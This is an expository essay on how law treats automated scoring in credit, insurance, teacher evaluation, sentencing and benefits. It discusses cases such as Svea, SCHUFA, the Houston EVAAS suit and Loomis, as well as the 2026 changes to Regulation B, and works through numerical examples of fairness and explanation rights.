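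A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same but let countries keep an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception, and in 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court reasoned more narrowly than Stevens, holding that a law meant to equalize premiums could not contain an exception with no end date. As a result, according to Sargeant and Magnusson, insurers must look for information that is closer to the real risk and is not itself a protected characteristic.

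Suppose young men's car accidents cost an insurer €1,000 a year on average and young women's cost €600. The insurer can no longer charge those two prices. If equal numbers of each buy a policy, it has to charge everyone €800 unless it measures something else, such as how far and how fast each customer drives. If it sets prices by driving, and men and women drive differently, their average premiums will probably still differ. *Test-Achats* prohibits using sex to set prices but does not require the averages to match.

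Neither ruling gave anyone a right to be assessed on her own body or habits. The Los Angeles department could comply by pooling all its employees, which is a cruder generalisation than dividing them into two groups. The rulings protect people from being treated differently because of particular characteristics, and legislators have not protected every characteristic equally. Sargeant and Magnusson point out, for example, that British law lets financial firms use age to price risk.

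### Whether a right to be treated as an individual makes sense

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended generalising in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He argued that a generalisation is irrational if it has no factual basis, but not if it is true of a group more often than of other people, even when it isn't true of every member. He also argued that assessments that look individual are generalisations too. A bank that refuses someone because she missed payments last year is relying on what happened with other people who had missed payments. She may have changed her ways, just as a particular woman may die young even though women live longer than men on average.

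This is a serious problem for the tribunal's distinction between a person's own record and other people's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a lender that approves any category of applicant whose default rate is 8% or less.

| Applicants | Share who would default | If the lender knows only sex | If the lender knows only income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 women with steady incomes | 3% | Approved | Approved |
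| 500 women with irregular incomes | 9% | Approved | Refused |
| 500 men with steady incomes | 4% | Refused | Approved |
| 500 men with irregular incomes | 16% | Refused | Refused |

If the lender knows only applicants' sex, it approves all the women, whose average default rate is 6%, and refuses all the men, whose average is 10%. It suffers 60 defaults and turns away 900 men who would have repaid. If it knows only their income, it approves the same number of people and suffers 35 defaults, but turns away 875 people who would have repaid, 455 women and 420 men. The "individual" assessment is much better for the lender but refuses almost as many reliable borrowers. Each of the 875 can complain that the lender judged them by what other people with irregular incomes do.

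Schauer thought that people tend to give race and some other visible traits more weight than the evidence supports, and that there can be good reason to ignore such a trait even when it is predictive. On his view, the objection to Svea would concern its use of sex and language in particular, and the tribunal's general objection to statistical models would go too far.

Benjamin Eidelson, another legal philosopher, tried to defend the right to be treated as an individual without banning statistics. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he ties the right to respect for a person's autonomy and sets two conditions. A decision maker must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how a person has shaped her life through her choices. And when judging what she will choose to do, the decision maker must not belittle her ability to make that choice for herself.

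Svea fails the first condition. The man had been making decisions about work, spending and debt for years, and the company could have asked about them. Its own registers showed that he had no defaults, yet his sex and first language, which he had not chosen, could still lead to a refusal.

The account also explains why the 875 people have a weaker complaint than the 900. The lender at least looked at something about their own lives. But irregular income often results from a factory closing rather than a choice, so this reply is more convincing for some of them than for others.

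A lender can reply that gathering evidence costs money. Sargeant and Magnusson note that Svea's credit was tied to the value of each online purchase, which made detailed background checks difficult or even impossible. How much evidence counts as "reasonably available" must depend partly on how much is being lent, and a small purchase on credit does not justify the inquiries that a mortgage does. Collecting more evidence also intrudes further into people's finances. Still, a few questions about income and debts would have made an online form only slightly longer.

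Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a different difficulty in *We Are All Different* (2011). If treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, sex counts like any other relevant information. Svea would then have to add income to its model but would have no reason to remove sex. Eidelson's version has a similar consequence, because it allows statistical evidence alongside evidence of a person's choices. It also fits *Manhart* poorly. By Eidelson's standard, the pension fund's worst omission was arguably that it didn't consider who smoked, and the Supreme Court let that continue.

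So a right to be treated as an individual explains well what was wrong with Svea's omissions, but explains poorly why it could not use sex. The ban on using sex needs a separate justification, such as the history of the trait's misuse or the unfairness of disadvantaging people for something they cannot change. Eidelson's first condition has another weakness when decisions are repeated. It protects people only to the extent that evidence of their choices exists, and someone whom lenders have always refused has no repayments to show. The lender then has little to use except statistics about others.

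### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

Discrimination law could stop Svea because the score used protected characteristics. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since May 2018, gives people rights regardless of which characteristics are used to score them. In a separate proceeding, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman found that Svea's online credit service made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. JD Supra reports that the company had 30 days to change the information it gave borrowers so they could understand the reasons for a decision.

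Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such a decision when it is necessary for a contract with her, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or when she has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, she can demand human intervention, put her own case and contest the decision.

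The word "solely" seemed to exclude credit agencies, which calculate scores but do not lend. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known agency, made that argument in a case the EU Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no further action, and OQ sued.

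The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German judges who referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, OQ could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how the score worked, and the agency, which did, would have no duty to explain it. Judge Lin reasoned similarly about Workday when she noted that a filter hidden by the vendor could leave nobody liable.

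The Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so people do not have to object before it protects them. The court left the German judges to decide whether a national law on scoring could authorise SCHUFA's practice, but expressed serious doubts about that law.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below a cutoff, and the other has an employee weigh the score against income and savings. Under Article 22, the score counts as a decision about the first bank's applicants but may not count as one about the second's, even though SCHUFA did the same thing for both. A lender can therefore take the agency's scoring outside Article 22 by giving staff a real say in the outcome. That may be an improvement for applicants. But an employee who refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores adds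 very little, and an applicant will find it hard to prove how often that happens.

### Dun and Bradstreet Austria: what explanation is owed

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. Austrian authorities ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, but it gave her so little information that she had to go back to court. According to the Vienna court that heard the dispute, the information she received even suggested that her credit was particularly good.

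The case concerned Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result.

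A company that regards the details as a trade secret must still give them to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to know. National law may not replace that weighing with a general rule excluding access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Explanations of the kind the court suggested can quickly expose direct discrimination. If Svea had explained its decision honestly, the Finnish borrower would have learned that it would have approved him if he were a woman. Such explanations also help with the next application if the applicant can change the factor in question. Someone who learns that they would have been approved with €2,000 less debt knows how much to pay off, but applicants can't change their mother tongue.

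The same right makes some group fairness measures riskier. Liu and colleagues suggested a lending policy that may set a lower cutoff for a disadvantaged group. A refused applicant from the other group could ask for an explanation and learn that the lender would have approved her with the same finances if she had belonged to the disadvantaged group. She would then have strong evidence of direct discrimination. In Britain the lender would have no defence, because judges quoted by Sargeant and Magnusson held that direct discrimination cannot be justified "however benign the motives".

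### Article 86 and the attempt to rewrite Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain clearly the system's role in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final choice, so it covers a bank whose employee weighs the score. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A points table that people drew up by hand may fall outside the Act, because it may not count as AI.

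The date from which people can use the right is not entirely clear, but on the wording of the law, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a law that postponed some of the Act's duties. The text on EUR-Lex postpones three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, but it does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

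But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A bank could argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027. It could also rely on the Act's grace period for systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules take effect and whose design has not changed significantly since. An applicant can reply that legislators would have listed Article 86 with the postponed sections if they had wanted to delay it. Until a court decides, applicants are safer relying on the GDPR's right to an explanation.

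Article 22 itself was nearly rewritten. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to turn it into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. A firm could then have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would have helped lenders, because under the present wording an applicant can object that a bank employee could have read her file.

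Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text appeared to have removed the change to Article 22. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's article and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describe data protection changes on AI training and the handling of pseudonymised data, but neither mentions a change to Article 22.

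The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have proposed to the privacy parts of the package. The original Article 22 was still in force in December 2026.

### Explained, checked and still unequal

None of these rights depends on how a lender treats anyone else. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who has been in their current job for less than two years. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, and 900 applicants in each group would repay.

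| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 400 |
| Refused, among the 900 who would repay | 150 (17%) | 330 (37%) |

Reliable borrowers in group B are more than twice as likely to be refused. The bank can still truthfully tell all 600 refused applicants that a longer time in the job would have led to approval. An employee can check every file and find that the bank applied its rule correctly. The rule also satisfies individual fairness if time in the job is the agreed measure of similarity.

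Contesting refusals does not necessarily narrow the gap. If 40 people from each group contest and half of them succeed, the approval rates rise from 80% and 60% to 82% and 62%, which are still 20 percentage points apart. Twice as many people were refused in group B, so the same number of challenges means that they contested at half the rate. That could easily happen if they have less time or less confidence in the bank. Over the following years, more people in group A will build a record of repaid loans, so a bank that later scores applicants on that record may widen the gap without considering ethnicity.

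A member of group B could claim indirect discrimination, and the bank would have to justify its rule, just as Amsterdam would have had to justify its model. To start the claim, she would need the figures in the table, but her right of access covers only her own data. The underlying difficulty, as Sargeant and Magnusson describe it, is that the law presupposes an identifiable harm to an individual and was not designed to reduce harm across a whole system.

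The bank may not have the figures either, because European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The AI Omnibus loosens that restriction through a new Article 4a, which lets firms process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as lending decisions do. From December 2027, companies that develop high-risk systems will have to look for bias. Article 4a permits a bank that only uses such a system to look for bias, but states that it creates no obligation to do so.

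The Finnish case got further because a public official brought it. The ombudsman obtained the scoring rules, could see how they scored men, women and speakers of each language, and asked the tribunal to prohibit the whole practice. With only an explanation of his own score, the man might have learned why Svea refused him without learning that people with other first languages fared even worse.

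## Houston's teachers: dismissal on a yearly score

European law lets a refused borrower ask how an automated score came about, but teachers in Houston's public schools could not find out how a private company had calculated the scores that threatened their jobs. Their school district could not find out either. In 2014 nine teachers and their union sued the district. Because the district is a public body, they could rely on due process, which Derek Mobley cannot use against Workday, and they did not have to show that the scores favoured any group over another.

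### How the score worked

The software company SAS produced the scores with a system called EVAAS. According to the American Federation of Teachers, EVAAS predicts pupils' results from their earlier tests. A teacher's "value added" is the average gap between their pupils' actual and predicted results. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the benchmark was average growth across the state in the same grade or course. SAS then divided each teacher's result by its standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move it. If the resulting index was below −2, the teacher was rated "well below" average, and from −2 up to −1, "below".

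Suppose two teachers' pupils both score an average of 2.5 points less than predicted, and individual pupils typically score 8 points above or below their predictions. A teacher with 16 pupils has a standard error of 2 points and an index of −1.25. A teacher with 64 pupils has a standard error of 1 point and an index of −2.5. The evidence against the second teacher is stronger even though her pupils did no worse.

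A teacher's score also depends on how the students were taught the year before. If a fourth-grade teacher drills a class for the test and the gain fades over the summer, the predictions for the fifth-grade teacher's students will be too high.

Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on their scores, and it judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. Over three years, 20%, 24% and 25% of those teachers left. Few went through formal dismissal. The union identified 12 members with permanent contracts whom the district had pushed out over low scores, and all had resigned, retired or moved to other posts.

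### Four claims and one survivor

The district asked Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith to reject the case without a trial, and in May 2017 he rejected three of the teachers' four claims. Procedural due process concerns how a government reaches a decision, while substantive due process concerns whether the rule behind the decision is reasonable at all.

| Claim | The teachers' argument | Smith's ruling |
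|---|---|---|
| Procedural due process | Teachers could not check or challenge their scores | Could go to trial |
| Substantive due process: rationality | The scores had no rational connection to good teaching | Failed, because governments may use blunt tools |
| Substantive due process: vagueness | The system did not tell teachers how to score higher | Failed, because teachers knew what the system measured and that low scores could cost them their jobs |
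| Equal protection | Supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores | Failed, because this did not classify teachers and the scores were rational anyway |

The equal protection claim came closest to individual fairness. The teachers argued that the district had treated them differently from similar colleagues for no good reason. Because they did not allege discrimination against a protected group, the Constitution required only a rational basis for the difference, which is a very low standard. A judge in an earlier Tennessee case had suggested that rating teachers by whether Nashville's baseball team had a winning season would fail it. Houston's scores were far better than that, and one of the teachers' experts agreed that they were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

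Smith also cited a ruling that a 68% confidence level was good enough for such scores, since civil courts decide cases on a 51% likelihood. The comparison is loose because a 68% confidence level is how often a statistical method captures the true value, not how likely a particular teacher is to be ineffective.

The procedural claim survived because the district must tell a teacher facing dismissal the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Texas law gave teachers a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but none of these helped them check how their scores were calculated. SAS would not disclose its formula or code, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert failed to reproduce the scores despite having much more access than any teacher would get.

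Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought the teachers had the stronger case in one respect, because drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disagreed about value-added scores.

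The district objected that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed that the company could keep its secrets, but said the district could not then base dismissals on them. By "accuracy" he meant only that SAS had followed its own rules and used the right data. If the company had published everything, the district could have kept using a crude formula to dismiss teachers. A disparate-impact claim like the one in *Teal* could have forced the district to justify the formula itself.

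### Correcting one score

The district explained in an FAQ for teachers why it would not recalculate a score after finding a mistake. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, and the new analysis could change every other teacher's report. Smith called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

The district did not say how large the changes might be, and most would probably be tiny. Suppose the system compares 1,000 teachers with their own average, and a correction raises one teacher's result by 10 points. Every other teacher's result then falls by 0.01 points relative to the average. If a teacher's standard error is one point, that drop can move the index from −2.00 to −2.01 and the rating from "below" to "well below". The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

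This leaves the district without a good way to treat similar teachers alike. If it leaves the mistake in place, the affected teacher does worse than an identical colleague whose data were right. If it corrects only her score, it measures her against a different average from everyone else's. Rerunning the whole analysis is the consistent choice, but some teachers would change category even though their teaching had not changed, and the district might already have dismissed one of them. The strict cutoff makes these problems worse, and Dwork and colleagues' formula would rule it out for scores this close.

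### The settlement

Smith's ruling allowed the teachers to go to trial but did not decide the case in their favor. The two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. The union said the agreement ended such dismissals in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the standard. The district had already stopped using EVAAS.

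The scores may also have disadvantaged some groups of teachers. Education Week (2017) reports that the plaintiffs argued teachers of English learners or high-achieving pupils risked lower scores. Under Title VII, the plaintiffs would have had to connect that pattern to a characteristic such as race or national origin, but their due process claim did not require that connection.

The district's teachers went back to court in August 2023, after a new superintendent announced an evaluation system that would eventually have helped determine jobs and pay. Within about a week of the union's lawsuit, district managers replaced that system with a state-approved one, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD adopts state-approved teacher evaluation system in response to lawsuit* (2023).

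### The balancing test

How much procedure the Constitution requires depends on a test that Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out for the U.S. Supreme Court. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits ended. He argued that he should have had a hearing first. Powell weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
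2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so Powell expected most recipients to cope better than people on welfare while they appealed. The decisions were usually based on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would do little to improve them. Recipients could also see the agency's evidence and respond to it before payments stopped. Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family was sleeping in one bed.

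Powell measured the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An individual's right to a procedure therefore depends partly on how often the process errs across all cases. Suppose an independent check costs $2,000 and catches three-quarters of wrongful dismissals. If 2% of 1,000 dismissals are wrongful, the checks save 15 jobs at about $133,000 each. If 20% are wrongful, they save 150 jobs at about $13,000 each. Courts do not calculate this mechanically, and Powell said that cost alone is not decisive. But someone wrongly dismissed by a usually reliable system has a weaker claim to extra safeguards than someone wrongly dismissed by an unreliable one.

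Smith quoted the second factor without working through all three, but each favours the teachers, who stood to lose their livelihoods. As for the risk of error, nobody outside SAS was checking for mistakes, and chance alone would cause some. If the index works as designed, an exactly average teacher has about a 2% chance of falling below −2 in any year, and about an 11% chance of doing so at least once in five years. Waiting for two bad years in a row before dismissing anyone would almost remove that danger, but it would not help a teacher whom the system credits with the wrong pupils every year. On the public interest, rerunning the analysis would be expensive, but the district could stop using the scores in dismissals and rely on classroom observation. The teachers also lacked the access to evidence that had counted against Eldridge.

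### A secret score in sentencing

A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to use a secret score in criminal sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His file included a report from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge cited the report when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

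Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose formula was a trade secret. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, answered that he could see the score and check the 21 questions and answers listed with it, such as how often the police had arrested him. Houston's teachers could not check even the data behind their scores. But Loomis still could not find out how much each answer counted or whether the program had added the answers up correctly.

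He also claimed a right to an individualised sentence, based on his own character and conduct. COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people, and Bradley accepted that it can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department warned that someone who was young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and had a record of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. Bradley still thought the score could help a judge individualise a sentence by adding information, as long as the judge was free to disagree with it.

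The court set conditions on the score's use. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Reports must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said it would have been the same without the score.

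That assurance is hard to test. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, cites research on anchoring, in which a number influences later judgements even when it is weak evidence. It also objects that the warnings do not tell judges how serious the criticisms are, and that judges lack the information to discount the score sensibly. It suggests excluding tools with secret methods. *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the court misapplied precedent and offered little more than warning labels. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, admitted that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining the tool.

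A sentence is also less individualised when the judge counts the same facts twice. The trial judge said the COMPAS score reinforced what Loomis's history already suggested. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so the two agreed partly because they used the same evidence. Nobody could tell how much of the agreement this explained without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

*Loomis* and the Houston ruling are harder to reconcile on secrecy than on how much the score mattered. Houston's lawyers had also called their score only one factor, but Smith did not believe them because the district aimed to remove 85% of low scorers. On secrecy, Smith thought a person must be able to verify the calculation, while Bradley was satisfied with a chance to verify the inputs and argue against the result.

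### Florida's unreadable notices

A federal ruling of January 2026 is closer to Smith's view. After the pandemic, Florida reviewed more than four million people's eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Caseworkers and a state computer system assembled the termination notices from standard reason codes. In *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that due process requires reasons detailed enough for a recipient to assess whether the decision is accurate.

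Florida published its income limits, but in a table that Howard understood only after extensive testimony at the trial. Officials themselves could not interpret the notices consistently. The ruling therefore supports Houston's teachers on the need to be able to check a decision. But because Florida's formula was not secret, the ruling does not settle what happens when a company's trade secrets prevent such a check.

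The state also repeated mistakes. *Case Explainer*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), describes a one-year-old whose coverage the state ended after apparently failing to count everyone in the household. The state did the same thing again after the family sued. Suppose the monthly income limit is $3,000 for three people and $3,600 for four, and the state counts only three people in a family of four that earns $3,300. The family could spot the error if the notice gave the household size as three, but not if it said only "ineligible".

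The state dismissed the errors described at trial as four cases out of four million, much as Powell had set aside rare exceptions. Howard replied that the evidence showed a significant risk of error throughout the process. She ordered Florida to stop ending this coverage on income grounds until its notices include the household size, the income counted, the eligibility category and the limit applied. WLRN (2026) reports that the state also had to send new notices to roughly 500,000 people who had lost coverage. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Florida had treated any racial or other group worse, or that their own terminations were mistaken.

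## Two American rewrites of 2026: the federal credit rule and Colorado's AI law

A judge had to tell Florida's Medicaid office to explain its refusals, but American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. In 2026 the federal government rewrote its main rule on credit discrimination, and Colorado replaced its law on AI decisions. Both rewrites kept a person's right to learn something about a decision against her but removed a protection against decisions that unintentionally harm a group.

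### A refusal with reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and reliance on public assistance. The Act covers business loans as well as personal ones.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to meet internal standards or reach the minimum score.

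Suppose a complex model gives an applicant 580 points and the lender requires 600. The notice might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a $5,000 loan. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Your credit card balances are high compared with your limits.
> - Your monthly income has varied widely over the past year.
> - You moved to your current address less than six months ago.

The applicant can check all three facts and object if one is wrong, but she cannot tell how much each one counted. With a complex model, that question may have no single answer. Suppose someone with none of these problems scores 660. High balances lower the score by 30 points. Irregular income or a recent move alone lowers it by 10, but the two together lower it by 50 because the model treats the combination as a warning sign.

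| Problem | Points lost if it is her only problem | Points regained if she fixes only this one |
|---|---|---|
| High card balances | 30 | 30 |
| Irregular income | 10 | 40 |
| Recent move | 10 | 40 |

Her card balances are the main reason for the refusal by the first measure and the least important by the second, though both measures describe the model correctly. The difference matters little when a notice has room for all three reasons. But according to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, so when a model has hundreds of inputs, the choice of measure can determine which reasons the applicant sees.

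The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on such models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the first required lenders to give precise reasons even when their models were too complex for them to identify those reasons. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), the second barred lenders from relying on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately and specifically describe the refusal. For example, if a model marked someone down for shopping at pawnshops, the lender could not just tick "insufficient income".

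The bureau withdrew the first circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the Act and Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the 2026 rule, says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule left the section on notices untouched. A lender still has to give a reason, though it may now find it easier to argue that a vague one is specific enough.

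### What the federal rule changed

The CFPB published its new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21 and made three main changes.

The most important change removed the "effects test", credit law's name for disparate impact. Since 1977 Regulation B had said that Congress intended the test to apply to lending, much as it does to employment. The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women than men. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness at that level of borrowing.

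Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion is unlawful only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic, "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis.

That is hard to prove against a lender that retrains its model every few months, because the training process may select a criterion that nobody at the company chose. Suppose an audit then shows that the criterion doubles refusals of Black applicants without improving predictions, and the lender is indifferent and keeps using it. The old test would have required the lender to justify the criterion or drop it, but under the new wording the lender can reply that it never intended the result. In the *Workday* case, Judge Lin held that knowing about a disparity is not enough to show intent.

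The second change concerns people who never apply. Regulation B used to forbid statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying, and its commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The rule now covers only words and images directed at applicants or potential applicants. These break the rule only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that they would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A lender still may not tell a retired man that he needn't bother applying, but encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging anyone else.

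NCLC expects lenders to use this freedom to aim advertisements for their best loans at selected groups. Approval rates could fail to show this. If a lender advertises to 10,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and 5% of each apply, it receives 500 applications from group A and 100 from group B. It can approve 60% of each, making the selection rates equal. Those rates don't count the 8,000 people in group B whom the lender left out of the campaign, and none of them receives a notice of reasons. Choosing an audience by race could still break other laws, including the Fair Housing Act if the loans are mortgages.

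The third change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve credit for disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. They may still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Previously it was enough that members of the group probably would not get credit, or would get it on worse terms. The rules for non-profit and government programmes did not change.

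Such a programme was the clearest legal way to adopt the kind of policy Liu and colleagues proposed, a lower cutoff for a disadvantaged group. A lender can still lower its cutoff for everyone, or design a loan for people with no credit history, whatever their race. The new evidence requirement also turns a remedy for groups into something closer to an individual test. For instance, a lender might be able to show that its standards exclude many older people, but not that it would have refused a particular 70-year-old because of age.

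Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the bureau is also withdrawing a 2020 advisory on how to set up these programmes.

### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB justifies ending the effects test mainly by the text of the credit law. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court explained that a discrimination law does so when its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just the actors' mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise … unavailable". The credit law forbids only discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed characteristic,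 which the bureau reads as a reference to motive.

Opponents point to a second provision of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination because of race and other characteristics in home loans and similar transactions. This provision also has no wording about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 ruling that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the provision sits beside an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than protected characteristics, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status or using age in a scoring system. This difference is real, but it is a narrow basis for treating two similar bans on lending discrimination so differently.

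The Act also requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation "was intentional" when setting punitive damages. Consumer groups argue that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The bureau answers that the phrase may distinguish degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

The opponents' best evidence is the Act's history. A Senate committee reported in 1976 that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named *Griggs* as a guide. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on such reports when it adopted the effects test the next year. The bureau objects that committee reports are not law and cannot add words to the statute. It also gives little weight to the court rulings. By its count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act covers disparate impact, with little analysis of the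 text, and two others have assumed so without deciding. One consumer group told the bureau that no court had ruled the other way.

The bureau's reading is plausible, but the bureau has to explain why regulators read the Act differently for nearly fifty years. Courts will not defer to either interpretation, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

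The bureau also gives a constitutional reason. It fears that lenders trying to avoid disparate-impact claims will balance their decisions by race, and it cites the ruling against Harvard's admissions policy. Some opponents reply that a lender, unlike a university, can approve one applicant without refusing another.

That reply is only partly right. In the earlier lending example, a lender required to equalise opportunity between two groups refused about 9% of the larger group's best applicants. So a lender pursuing equal rates can hurt people in one group even when it has no fixed number of loans to give. But the effects test never required equal rates. A lender could comply by dropping a criterion that predicted nothing. That would change the rule for everybody, and the lender would not need to consider any applicant's race.

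Opponents said that disparate impact matters most for automated models, because intent is so hard to prove. The bureau replied that the liability might burden AI developers and hold back models that could extend credit to more people. It received about 64,500 comments, and most of those on its proposal were opposed, but the bureau adopted the rule as proposed.

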